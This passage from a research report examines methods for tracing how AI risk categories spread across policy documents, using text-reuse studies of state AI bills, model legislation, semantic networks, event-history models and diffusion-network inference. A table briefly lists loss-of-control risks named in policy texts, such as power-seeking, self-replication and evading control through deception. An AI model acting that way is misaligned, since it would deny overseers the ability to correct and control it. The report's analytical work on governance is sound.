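| Governance failure | AI welfare and rights |
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems, and attacks on them | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |

"Governance failure" means that rules or oversight are too weak to manage AI. The scoring instructions excluded descriptions of an oversight body unless the document explained how oversight might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since concluded that the model did not interpret this category well enough for the category's high ranking to be used. It also found that the model tended to score documents as covering risks when they contained language about governance. Kappa can miss this kind of error because a model can make the same misreading consistently.

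The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the project expanded to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026. The three least-covered risks stayed the same. The researchers check samples of the classifications and correct the tool, but according to their project page, a systematic validation study is still under way.

The list of categories is a bigger obstacle to tracing catastrophic risks than the model's errors are. One category combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In the federal study, 112 documents mentioned it, but that total doesn't separate those about biological weapons from those about malware. The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of this category and the fraud category. If the model was given the swapped definitions, some or all of the 112 documents might be about fraud.

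A second category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers weapons development, offensive cyber skills and self-proliferation. All three items in the executive order's definition could fit there, and two of them could equally fit the first category. The high-ranking security category covers weaknesses in AI systems, not cyberattacks carried out by AI. A researcher who matched it to the "cyberattack" item on the catastrophic list would greatly overstate how far that item had spread.

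Counting brief mentions also makes a category look more widespread. Of the 112 federal documents that mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, only 48 set out measures detailed enough to score a 3.

### Asking language models how similar two texts are

A researcher can ask a language model to compare two documents directly instead of coding each one separately. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested this at the Japan AI Safety Institute in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. They compared a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including Executive Order 14110. Five language models scored each pair from 0 to 5 on 15 subjects.

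Scores varied substantially between models, even though every model received the same instructions and extracted material. Three researchers then scored two of the pairs, one of which included the order. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average. On the institute's scale, 2 points separate "largely aligned" from "limited overlap", which is enough to reverse a conclusion about convergence.

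The three researchers mostly agreed, but they had all read summaries and comparisons written by a model, and might have disagreed more if they had read the original documents independently. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models' answers, which would reduce the quirks of any one model but can't correct a mistake that all the models make. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also warn that commercial models' assessments of AI legislation vary with the wording of the prompt.

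### When "safety" refers to different things

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the United States, the EU and China use shared words such as "safety" but regulate different things. Their argument challenges an assumption behind coding documents by risk category, which is that a category means roughly the same thing in each jurisdiction.

They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction they built a *semantic network*, in which a line joins two terms that tend to occur close together. A program moved a window of 15 terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. It then scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information:

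NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. A score of 1 means the terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance.

The terms most closely associated with "safety" differed:

| Jurisdiction | Closest term | Second closest |
|---|---|---|
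| EU | Health (0.517) | Security (0.319) |
| United States | Robustness (0.383) | Reliability (0.342) |
| China (*anquan*) | Stability (0.242) | Evaluation or testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang also looked for terms linked to other well-connected terms, which they interpret as the main tools of regulation. In the EU these included conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements. The American network centred on areas where AI is used, such as education, employment and finance, and the Chinese network on generated content and its labelling. They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, while the United States treats it as a system to optimise and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable.

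The European result is based on plenty of text, since "health" appeared in 975 windows and 715 of those also contained "safety". However, some of the association arises because "health and safety" is a stock phrase in product law. This is compatible with Guo and Zhang's reading, because the AI Act builds on the EU's product rules.

The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in 15 windows. A 15-term window that moves forward one term at a time covers a single word 15 times, so each word probably occurred only once. "Safety" appeared in 14 of the windows for one word and 12 for the other. A single sentence listing all three qualities could produce these counts, and one sentence is too little to establish how the United States understands safety.

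Translation may account for part of the Chinese result. The English-language networks have separate entries for "safety" and "security", while *anquan* covers both. Some of the association between *anquan* and social stability may therefore come from passages where an English drafter would have written "security".

The study is a good reason not to count two governments' use of "safety" as agreement. It provides less evidence about specific dangers, because neither weapons nor cyberattacks appear among the 20 closest terms listed for any of the three jurisdictions. Chinese and American officials can understand safety differently and still both worry that AI will write malware.

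### What looser matching costs

Looser methods find more cases of borrowing, but each match is weaker evidence, because unrelated documents will often match too. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a researcher knows which pairs of instruments in a test collection involve borrowing, and finds these rates:

| Type of match | Pairs with borrowing | Pairs without borrowing | Ratio |
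|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive nine-word run | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Both cover cyberattack | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |

The word match misses 70% of real cases of borrowing and the category match misses only 5%, but a word match is much stronger evidence when it occurs. If a researcher initially puts the chance that a new pair involves borrowing at 20%, finding the nine-word run raises it to 88%, whereas finding that both texts cover cyberattack raises it only to 28%.

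Category matches are therefore most useful for choosing which pairs to read closely. The researcher can then look for details that survive paraphrase and translation, such as an unusual number, the same items in the same odd order, or a shared mistake. For example, a Chinese rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be better evidence of a link to the American order than one that mentioned cyberattacks, even if the two texts had no words in common.

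## What text-reuse studies of legislation have found

Political scientists have measured copied text in American legislation for more than a decade, and several research teams have now done the same for AI policy. Some found templates reappearing from state to state, while others found that states rarely copy one another's AI bills. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as copying.

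### Checking the scores against other evidence

A reuse score helps trace policy only if it rises when two bills propose similar policies. Linder and colleagues tested this on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Aligning the bills word by word produced about 225 million matches, most of them trivial. The median score was 18, the score for six matching words in a row. About 1.3 million matches (0.6%) scored above 100, and 43,000 (0.02%) scored above 1,000.

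The team compared the scores with three kinds of outside evidence. On one of these, the National Conference of State Legislatures' subject tables, alignment did only slightly better than simple word counts.

Another test used a policy diffusion network that Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke had inferred from the order in which states adopted policies over 35 years. The network links two states when one frequently followed the other. In one version of the analysis, a link between two states was associated with a 46% higher total alignment score. The agreement is encouraging because adoption dates and shared wording are separate kinds of evidence. But the analysis controlled for the years of data available for each state, not the number of bills, so busy legislatures could have high totals because they offer more bills to match.

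The last test compared the political views of the bills' sponsors across about 90 million pairs of bills. For a typical pair, the distance between the sponsors' views made almost no difference to the score. Among the highest-scoring pairs it made a large difference, and the sponsors tended to have similar views. This is what one would expect if high scores reflect shared proposals and low scores are mostly noise.

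Linder and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on high scores, and suggest a threshold of 50 or more for finding very similar proposals. The weapons clauses in Illinois HB 3506 and California's SB 53 are almost the same, but they would score 31, which is above the median and below the threshold. A method that works well for finding copied bills can therefore miss a copied item in a list of risks.

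Among pairs of bills from different states, 0.66% of Republican pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. Linder and colleagues attribute the difference to Republicans' more unified ideology. National groups that supply the same draft to legislators in many states could produce a similar pattern.

### Which legislatures copy

Hansen and colleagues asked why some states rewrite a policy when they adopt it and others keep the existing text. They studied 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including laws that let parents leave newborns safely with the authorities. For each state's law, they calculated its similarity to every earlier state's law on the same policy and kept the highest score.

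Legislatures copied more when they were less professional, meaning that they had shorter sessions, less staff funding and lower pay for members. The model predicted a similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 100, about 21 points lower for California's legislature, the most professional, than for New Hampshire's, the least. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Staff funding seemed to explain the result best, but its effect was not statistically significant in a model that made weaker assumptions about the data.

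The average score across all 12 policies was 63, so two laws on the same subject can look fairly similar without much copying. Indiana's 2000 law on abandoned newborns scored 71 against Texas's 1999 law. It contained passages copied from Texas but set a different age limit and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, but a small change in wording greatly widened the law by extending the right to use deadly force to people at work.

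States that adopted a policy later had higher scores. Hansen and colleagues suggest that states gradually settled on common provisions, but part of the increase could come from their method. The thirtieth state's law can be compared with up to 29 earlier laws, and the highest of 29 scores will usually exceed the highest of three, even if later states copy no more than earlier ones did.

Given these findings, a shortage of staff is unlikely to explain why the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York define catastrophic risk identically. California's legislature ranks highest on the index, Illinois's is fairly professional, and New York's has no limit on the length of its sessions. It is more plausible that the states aligned their definitions deliberately, although a study of older laws on other subjects can't establish this.

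### Model bills

A model bill saves a legislator the work of drafting and gives an interest group a chance to have the same text enacted in many states. Half of the policies that Hansen and colleagues studied had a model bill. States were more likely to adopt these policies, and their laws on them scored about nine points higher for similarity.

Legislators who copy a template can also copy its mistakes, and a shared mistake is strong evidence of copying. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the error from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes templates for state lawmakers.

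A state can copy text from a model bill or from another state's law, and Hansen and colleagues did not try to distinguish between the two. They also could not be certain that six of their policies had no model bill, since some groups keep their drafts private. Their searches included web pages and news coverage, and in one case they asked a lobbyist.

LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, traced where the text of state bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy came from. For both kinds of ban, states borrowed extensively from interest groups and from one another, but interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care. States were more likely to borrow from states with similar party control, ideology and legislative professionalism.

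### Three templates for AI bills

For the ACLU and Brown University project, Pham and colleagues searched 1,804 AI bills for text from the three model bills by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ALEC and, reportedly, the software company Workday. They counted a bill as "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences, each ten words or longer, had a match of 80% or better in the bill.

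| Model bill | Text released or finalised | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress, Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
| Workday | March 2024, by the press | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

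At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4%) closely resembled any of the templates. The three totals are not strictly comparable because ten sentences are a smaller share of a long template than of a short one.

One of the matches shows that the method can detect known borrowing. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, was explicitly based on the Lawyers' Committee template. The program matched most of the two texts sentence by sentence in the same order, and showed that the bill had dropped the template's section on data security.

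Some dates in the table cast doubt on whether the bills were based on the templates. The Lawyers' Committee released its text in December 2023, so legislators had probably already introduced most of that year's four similar bills. The template may have drawn on those bills, or all of them may have drawn on an older text. The same doubt applies to the three bills from 2023 that resemble Workday's template.

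Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups may have contributed, but with so few bills and only part of 2025 covered, the fall could easily be chance.

The team could check its Workday results against earlier reporting. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* had found text matching the company's proposal in six state bills. The program found five of them, missed Connecticut's SB 2, and identified one that the investigation had not, Oklahoma's HB 3835. The table's total is higher and includes a bill from 2025, after the investigation was published.

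The Oklahoma bill shows the advantage of searching a whole collection, because reporters can miss a bill they have no reason to read. The Connecticut bill shows the drawback of a fixed threshold. A reporter can judge that one distinctive section came from a template, but a program that requires ten matching sentences will reject a bill with nine. Pham and colleagues also used only the latest version of each bill, so amendments could have removed matching text from Connecticut's.

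### Repetition within states

Other researchers compared AI bills with one another instead of with known templates. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found four patterns of similarity:

- Legislators reintroduced a bill in the same state in a later session.
- Legislators filed near-duplicates within a single session.
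- Bills in different states used similar rhetoric.
- Legislators occasionally reused text from another state's earlier session, but this was limited.

Kim concludes that similarity between bills often reflects legislative routine and political signalling more than direct diffusion. For example, a sponsor may refile a failed bill or introduce a duplicate to show support for a cause. Both would produce very high reuse scores even though no state had copied another's text.

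*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports much the same result. Repetition within states was common, copying across states was rare, and most cross-state copying involved definitions. The paper also covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, so it probably shares much or all of Kim's data and is weak independent confirmation.

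Refiled bills can inflate the counts for model bills. If a legislator adapts a template once and refiles the bill two years later, a count of similar bills rises by two, although the template reached that legislature only once. Linder and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding pairs of bills from the same state. A study of diffusion between states should do the same, or count each group of near-identical bills once.

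### Why both pictures can hold

The results for model bills are compatible with those for copying between states. Pham and colleagues found 25 matches in 1,804 bills, which is also a low rate. They show that templates reached several legislatures, but do not claim that most AI bills came from templates.

Their test also misses borrowing from sources other than the three templates. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, at least 20 states proposed bills in 2025 that were modelled on Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The test would count a bill adapted from Colorado's law only if it also resembled one of the templates. "Modelled on" may also mean that legislators followed Colorado's approach in their own words, which a search for shared text would mostly miss.

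The measured rate of copying also depends on whether researchers count pairs of bills or states. Suppose that, in a collection of 600 bills, 20 states each filed one bill copied from the same law. Those 20 bills and the original would make 210 matching pairs, about 0.1% of the 179,700 pairs in the collection. Copying would look rare by that measure, even though 40% of the states had done it.

Another explanation is the amount of text that a match requires, because a search for similar whole bills can overlook a shared definition.

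### Definitions as the place to look

The last explanation matters most for tracing risk categories, because a frontier AI law usually puts its list of catastrophic risks in a definition. Legislators can copy the list without adopting the original law's audits, penalties or reporting rules. They also have a practical reason to copy it, since a company working in several states can then assess the same risks for all of them.

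The main studies would treat such a copy very differently. The table shows this for a bill that copied only SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 100 words long.

| Study | What it measures | Likely result for the copied definition |
|---|---|---|
| Linder and colleagues | Best-matching stretch of two bills | More than 300 points before the discount for common wording, so probably a clear match |
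| Hansen and colleagues | Vocabulary of two whole laws | A small effect, because most of the text is different |
| Pham and colleagues | Number of sentences matching a template | Two or three matching sentences, well short of ten |

Even text alignment involves a judgement about definitions. Linder and colleagues count definitions of legal terms as boilerplate, which their scoring is meant to discount. That is sensible for a term such as "person", which thousands of bills define in similar words. The definition of catastrophic risk uses much rarer vocabulary, so its score would probably be reduced less.

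A low rate of copying between whole bills therefore doesn't show that states wrote their risk lists independently. States can also share a definition because they drew on the same source, rather than because one copied another. Many drafters, for example, could take their definition of "artificial intelligence" from federal law, as Executive Order 14110 did. A match on "catastrophic risk" is better evidence of copying between states because the term is newer and its definition combines a casualty figure, a dollar figure and a particular list of harms.

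### Guidance on AI in schools

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how a common source can connect documents. The study covers 1,539 pages of official guidance for primary and secondary schools (K-12) from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The guidance is advice, so states could copy it without passing a law.

The researchers counted the exact five-, eight- and ten-word sequences that each pair of documents shared. They also used embeddings to find sentences with similar meanings, with similarity thresholds of 0.80 for close paraphrases, 0.90 for near-duplicates and 0.98 for almost identical wording. Across the documents, they found 6,239 shared ten-word sequences and 88 shared sentences at the 0.98 threshold.

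The first figure overstates the extent of the copying because the sequences overlap. A copied passage of 200 words contains 191 ten-word sequences, so about 33 such passages could account for the total. The names of laws can inflate the five-word counts, because many of the documents refer to the same federal privacy laws. Two documents that each spell out "Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act" share two five-word sequences from that name alone.

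Some of the shared text came from a template by TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes guidance for schools. Wyoming used the template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah adapted it. A program that compared only state documents could link West Virginia directly to Utah, as if one had copied the other. Including TeachAI's template in the collection showed that a shared source was the better explanation.

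Memon and colleagues describe their measure as "undirected", meaning it doesn't show who influenced whom. The direction of influence in the TeachAI case comes from other evidence. TeachAI published its text for schools and education departments to adapt, and 28 of the 36 jurisdictions cite the organisation.

Dates would be hard to use here because the researchers collected only the latest version of each document. Oregon published the first state guidance in August 2023, but the version in the collection dates from June 2026. If that version shares a passage with guidance another state published in 2024, Oregon may have written the passage first or added it later.

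The study also compared shared text with citations. The documents contain 61 citations from one jurisdiction to another, but the citing document took something specific and acknowledged it in only eight cases. The other 53 were entries in reference lists, footnotes and lists of resources. Oregon, Washington and North Carolina were among the most cited, partly because they published early. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since California published second and only four others cite it. The paper discloses that Memon co-wrote Washington's guidance.

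Neighbouring states' sources overlapped no more than those of distant states. On average, two jurisdictions shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited, mostly federal law and a few national nonprofits. This suggests that states drew on common sources more than they copied their neighbours. A similar study of frontier AI policy would need to include possible sources outside government, such as the transparency framework Anthropic proposed to legislators.

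### What these collections leave out

Very little of this research concerns frontier models. The 1,804 bills in the ACLU and Brown project fell mainly into seven groups, and a bill could belong to more than one:

| Group | Bills |
|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 |
| AI task forces | 531 |
| Education | 335 |
| Consumer protection and regulation of AI systems | 319 |
| Health | 189 |
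| Law enforcement | 144 |
| Social media safety | 106 |

No group is devoted to catastrophic risk, so bills on that subject would probably fall under consumer protection and regulation, along with many bills about discrimination and automated decisions.

A larger collection has a similar mix. Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 about AI. They classified 61.7% as regulatory, but one in four only set up a task force, study or report. Bills that create a committee can share a lot of text about membership and deadlines without listing any risks. Average rates of copying across all AI bills are therefore a poor measure of how often legislators copy risk definitions.

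The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 150 state AI laws by July 2026, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois make up 2% of them. Even a strong pattern among those three could have almost no effect on a national average.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Pham and colleagues stopped collecting bills more than five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Kim's dissertation is dated that August. The related conference paper covers bills only up to 2025. New York's amending bill followed in January 2026 and the AI text of Illinois SB 315 appeared in May, so none of the collections can show whether those two states copied SB 53's final definition.

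The ACLU and Brown collection could still help with the earlier history, since it covers the period when California's SB 1047 and Illinois HB 3506 were introduced. A researcher could use each bill's risk definition as a template and search the other bills for matching passages, with a threshold low enough to catch a single clause. The results would show how widely the wording had spread before SB 53 became law, and whether any bill outside California had already combined the same items in the same order.

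## Using dates to order documents and infer paths

Dates can rule out borrowing, but it is harder to use them to show that borrowing happened. The simplest method is a first-appearance table, which lists the earliest document to name each risk category. Event-history models estimate whether earlier adoptions make a new one more likely. The most ambitious method, network inference, estimates which earlier adopter was the source.

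### First-appearance tables

To build a first-appearance table, a researcher puts the documents in date order, decides what counts as naming a category, and looks for the earliest document that names each one. The list below starts in 2023 and includes three documents from outside government: OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a safety report on one model; *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a research paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues; and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a company safety framework.

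| Document | Date | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 System Card* | March 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Power-seeking and self-replication |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | July 2023 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Evading control through deception |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy* | September 2023 | Biological | Yes | Acting autonomously against designers' intent |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Evading control through deception |
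| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | "Issues of control" |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | CBRN | Yes | No separate item |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Evading control |

The first appearances depend heavily on which of these documents the researcher includes:

| Documents included | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | March 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
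| Governments and legislatures only | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| State bills only | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |

Leaving out documents from companies and researchers moves every date by seven months and makes the White House look like the origin of the list. A timeline of state bills alone makes loss of control look like a late addition to two older categories, although all three had appeared together in 2023.

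Some documents are hard to classify. In July 2023 the White House published voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, which named biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and self-replication. If these commitments count as a government document, the second row of dates moves back to July. The dates also depend on the coding rule. A researcher who did not count power-seeking and self-replication as loss of control would date that category from July 2023 instead of March, even with every document included.

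The date a risk category first appears in a collection of documents is only the latest possible date of its origin. Adding documents can make that date earlier but never later. Researchers had written about losing control of AI for decades before 2023, so the timeline's starting year is a choice.

Another weakness of the tables above is that they record when a category enters but not when it leaves. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) tracks both. It groups national AI strategies by publication year, counts how often each policy element occurs, and looks for elements that appear or disappear over time. Grouping by year shows broad trends but hides the order of documents within a year, so the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration would both count as 2023.

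Recording deletions requires a separate entry for each version of a document. Otherwise, the Chinese standard that dropped chemical and biological weapons would appear either to still include them or never to have included them.

Legal duties can also appear in draft bills before they appear in any enacted law. CSIS reports that California's legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. The initial version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar duty. A table of enacted laws would show the duty first appearing in Illinois in 2026 and omit both earlier attempts.

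### Event-history models

An *event-history model* estimates how the chance of adopting a policy changes with circumstances, including how many other governments have already adopted it. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) explains the usual design for American states. The data have one row for each state in each year, starting when the first state adopts the policy. The outcome is 0 until a state adopts and 1 in the year it does, after which the state leaves the data. The states that remain are the *risk set*.

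A simple version of the model is:

log[h / (1 − h)] = a + b × (share of neighbouring states that have adopted) + other factors

Here h is the chance that a state still in the risk set adopts this year, and a and b are estimated from the data. The other factors might include the state's wealth or the party in power.

State lotteries give a realistic value for b. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry introduced the method in 1990 with a study of how lotteries spread. When Mallinson and Jansa fitted a model to lottery data up to 2013, b was around 3. Suppose a state with no adopting neighbours has a 4% chance of adopting in a given year. If half its neighbours adopt, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the chance becomes 16%.

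This doesn't prove that states copied their neighbours. Neighbouring states may have similar voters or budget problems, and the model can control only for influences the researcher measures. Mallinson and Jansa also point out that scholars have used the neighbour variable to represent learning in some studies and competition in others.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI laws. It covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt AI policies when unemployment or inflation was high. Neither adoption by neighbouring states nor adoption by ideologically similar states was a significant predictor.

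These null results are weak evidence against diffusion. The model had 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 adoptions, fewer than two per variable. It also treated very different laws as the same event. Utah's initiative to promote AI partnerships between universities and companies counted as an AI policy, and so would a law restricting facial recognition. States could copy particular clauses extensively without affecting a measure this broad.

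Mallinson and Jansa tested how much results change as a policy spreads. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted and refitted the same model after adding each year of adoptions. The estimated effect of neighbours shifted substantially while a policy had fewer than about 20 adopters, and statistical significance remained erratic after that. Neighbour adoption was significant at some stage for only 22 of the policies, and for some of those it later lost significance. Mallinson and Jansa support studying AI policy while it is still spreading and set no minimum number of adopters, but they warn against drawing general conclusions from an incomplete history.

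Far fewer than 20 states have adopted frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois do not border one another, so each passed its law with no adopting neighbour. In a model with only these three adoptions, no state with an adopting neighbour would have adopted a law itself. The estimate of b would tend towards minus infinity, as if a neighbour's law made adoption impossible. Mallinson and Jansa saw this kind of failure in their tests, where five policies produced values near −100 when only a handful of states had adopted them.

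Yearly data would also lose the order of the first two laws, California's and New York's, because both governors signed in 2025. A model that relates each adoption to the previous year's adopters would rule out any influence between the two. Daily data would fix this but would not increase the number of adopters.

### How an assumed delay selects a source

Event-history models usually estimate an average influence, such as that of neighbours in general. To identify a particular source, a researcher needs an assumption about how long copying takes. A common choice is the exponential curve:

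f(t) = λe^(−λt)

The delay between source and copy is t, and the average delay is 1/λ. If the average is 100 days, λ is 1/100 per day. Suppose a new bill could have taken its risk list from a document 30 days older or from one 200 days older. The curve gives f(30) = 0.0074 and f(200) = 0.00135. Their ratio is e^1.7, so if the two documents were equally plausible beforehand, the recent one is about 5.5 times as likely to be the source. If no other source was possible, it has an 85% chance.

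Nothing in the documents' wording contributed to that result. The preference for the recent document comes entirely from the curve, and a different curve can reverse it:

| Assumed delay | How likely the 30-day-old source is, relative to the 200-day-old one |
|---|---|
| Exponential, average 100 days | 5.5 times |
| Exponential, average two years | 1.3 times |
| Power law, proportional to 1/t | 6.7 times |
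| Rayleigh, peaking at 150 days | 0.36 times |

The *Rayleigh* curve is proportional to t × e^(−t²/2σ²), where σ is the delay at which it peaks. It starts at zero, rises and then falls. This seems more realistic for legislation, because a legislator needs time to read another state's law, draft a bill and wait for a session. If the curve peaks at 150 days, the older document becomes 2.8 times as likely as the recent one.

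### Inferring a network from many sequences

*Network inference* applies this kind of calculation to many policies at once, looking for pairs of governments in which one repeatedly follows the other. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010), in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*, developed a widely used algorithm called NetInf and applied it to 170 million blog posts and news articles. For state policies, it works as follows:

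1. The researcher lists the adopters of each policy in date order. Each list is an adoption sequence.
2. The program uses the delay curve to score every possible source for every adoption. Later adopters can never be sources for earlier ones.
3. Starting from an empty network, the program adds the tie that best improves the explanation of all the sequences together.
4. It keeps adding ties until it reaches a number the researcher has set, or until another tie would improve the explanation too little.

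The algorithm can infer paths from dates because it compares many policies. If states A, B and C adopt one policy in that order, C's source could be A or B. If C also follows A on ten policies that B never adopts, a tie from A to C is more likely. The algorithm assumes that each adoption has a single source and that the network stays the same throughout the data. Both assumptions fit poorly with a statute whose drafters combined a company's framework, an expert report and another state's definition.

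In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) applied NetInf to 187 policies in the American states and inferred a separate network for each year from 1960 to 2009. Each network had 300 ties and drew on the previous 35 years of data, which contained about 1,900 adoptions of 120 policies on average. They compared average delays of one, two, four and eight years and chose two because the resulting network best predicted later adoptions, although the choice of delay made little difference to the fit.

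Only about 10% to 20% of the inferred ties joined neighbouring states. Florida was a much more important source than earlier rankings had suggested. It was rarely the first state to adopt a policy, but when it was, New York and California often never adopted it, so they could not have been the source for the states that followed.

That reasoning depends on having every plausible source in the data. If Florida had taken its policies from an interest group outside the data, the algorithm would have identified Florida as the source. A network of frontier AI laws that left out companies and expert reports would probably overstate California's role in the same way.

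To check the network, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for reports that a law was "modeled after" another state's. States named as the model more often also had more outgoing ties, with a correlation of 0.70. New York and California accounted for part of this correlation, which fell to 0.50 on a logarithmic scale that reduced their weight. The check supports the network's ranking of influential states, but it did not test whether the algorithm had matched each source with the right followers. Linder and colleagues found a link between these ties and shared bill text, which is better evidence on that point because it compares pairs of states.

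*SPID*, by Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, presents a larger database covering 728 policies. The tutorial for NetworkInference, a software package that includes NetInf, uses these data to infer 872 of 2,450 possible ties. The six strongest all start in California, and one runs to Illinois. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Illinois took its frontier AI definition from California, but a pattern of following California on other subjects can't show where the wording of one bill came from.

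Newer methods combine the two approaches. *A diffusion network event history estimator* infers ties between states within an event-history model while accounting for each state's own characteristics. Mallinson and Jansa caution that such models are still sensitive to incomplete adoption histories.

### How many sequences are enough

A single sequence of adoptions gives very little evidence of who copied whom. Abrahao, Kleinberg and colleagues (2013) explain in *Trace Complexity of Network Inference* that only the tie between the first two adopters is unambiguous. The third could have copied either of them, and each later adopter has more possible sources. Even the first tie is certain only if the data include everyone who could have been a source.

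The number of sequences needed depends on the network:

- For a *tree*, a network with no loops, Abrahao and colleagues prove that the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of members.
- For networks in general, they prove that it can grow almost in proportion to the number of members multiplied by the largest number of ties that any member has.
- *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (2014) gives a condition for a different algorithm, in which the requirement grows with the cube of the number of true sources per member. Doubling the number of sources would multiply it by eight.
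- In simulations by Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, NetInf needed about two transmissions per tie when sequences were short, and about four when they were longer. In one small test, it used 24 sequences to recover a network of 20 members and 23 ties with only two errors.

These results give no universal minimum, but they show why a dozen frontier AI instruments that share one risk list are too few to infer paths from dates. The list provides only one sequence of dates. If each instrument after the first had one earlier source, the second would have one possible source, the third two, and so on up to eleven for the twelfth. Multiplying these gives 39,916,800 possible paths, all consistent with the same dates.

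The true path would have eleven ties, each used once. By the rule of thumb from the simulations, the researcher would need 22 to 44 transmissions, spread over several sequences in which the same ties recur. Splitting the list into weapons, cyberattack and loss of control would not provide three independent sequences, because a drafter who copies a whole definition takes all three items in one decision.

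Treating documents as the members of the network also gives the algorithm too little to learn from, because it needs repeated patterns of adoption. A state can adopt hundreds of policies over the years, but a finished document records only one adoption of the risk list. The researcher would have to replace the documents with the governments and companies that produced them, then collect many other AI policies that the same organisations had adopted. Even then, the network would describe the organisations' usual borrowing habits and might be wrong about this particular list.

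### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration show how a precise date can mislead. Biden signed the order two days before the declaration's announcement, which ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* dates to 1 November 2023. But the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, printed the order on 1 November, so a researcher who used the printing date would find no gap between the two documents.

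We can't infer much about borrowing from either gap, because officials must have been working on both texts during the same weeks. Both would have taken time to prepare, since the order fills 36 printed pages and the declaration needed the agreement of many governments.

An exponential delay curve would nevertheless favour the order as the declaration's source. With an average delay of 100 days, the order, at two days old, would be 3.2 times as likely as *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out 118 days before the declaration. The curve gives its highest scores to the shortest delays, including those too short for anyone to have read a document and negotiated a response. Requiring a minimum delay of two weeks would exclude the order, but it would also rule out any real borrowing from a draft.

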